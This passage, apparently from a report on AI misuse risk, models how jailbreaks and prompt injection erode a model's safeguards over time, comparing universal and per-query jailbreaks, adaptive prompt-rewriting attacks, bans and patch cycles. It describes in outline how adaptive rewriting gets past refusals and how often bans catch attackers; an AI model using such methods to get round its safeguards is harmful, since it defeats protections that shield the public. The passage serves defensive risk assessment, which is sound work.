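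The extra time E(r) depends heavily on whether a jailbreak can be reused. In the earlier ban example, each success took the attacker about ten accounts and 20 days. The delay would be 2,000 days if each of the 100 answers needed its own success, but only 20 days with a universal jailbreak. The example developer therefore updates the model and its filters every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if their price falls to what a novice might pay.

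The developer also keeps testing after release and promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month. To check that a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because attackers still had to carry out the rest of their projects.

Time is a better basis for a safety case than a fixed number of queries because it covers testers who adapt and lets a developer add up the effects of refusals, bans and fixes in one unit. But it also depends on experts' estimates of how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage they will do, and Clymer and colleagues describe their own version as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Their version covers only novices working alone, not well-funded groups. It also suits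 slow projects, such as those that take months of laboratory work, better than attacks that need only a few answers and are over before the developer can react.

### Attackers who learn from their failures

Most of the curves in earlier sections describe attackers who make independent attempts. A serious attacker learns from each refusal. Since this attacker could also make independent attempts, the best adaptive attack must do at least as well with the same number of attempts. The curves for independent sampling are therefore a lower bound on a skilled attacker's best success rate, if nothing else limits the attack.

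*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which a second model rewrote the prompt after each refusal. These usually succeeded within the first one or two rewrites, and further rewriting added little. Attacks from fixed templates worked at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts on each model, so a developer who had tested only the templates would have concluded that both models were nearly unbreakable.

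Anthropic makes a similar point about prompt injection, citing Nasr and colleagues (2025) on defences that failed against stronger, adaptive attacks. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, discusses a case in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed. He thinks training has made such attacks much harder, but he still wouldn't use an agent where one successful attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

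Detection is the strongest of the three usual reasons to think the real threat is smaller than the curves suggest, but it works mainly against attackers who need many attempts. The second reason, cost, is weak for chat models, where thousands of attempts cost less than a laptop. The third is that jailbroken models give poor answers, but this offers less protection than it used to, because stronger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken.

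If each attempt at an adaptive attack works 30% of the time, the attacker will succeed with 46% of accounts even if half of all failures lead to a ban. An attacker who needs only two or three attempts will usually succeed before any system has enough evidence to act.

A developer should therefore prepare for two different attackers. One is a patient novice who resends requests cheaply. The developer can reasonably assume this attacker has a million attempts if new accounts are easy to get, or a few hundred if identity checks and bans work as well as in the example. To measure the chance of a ban instead of guessing it, the developer should record how many failed attempts a red team can make before losing an account.

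The other attacker is an expert who may need very few attempts. A query limit hardly affects this person, so it is more useful to compare the hours of skilled work needed to find a jailbreak with the time the developer needs to discover and fix it. If experts need seven hours and the developer needs a month, whoever gets the jailbreak first can use it for most of that month.
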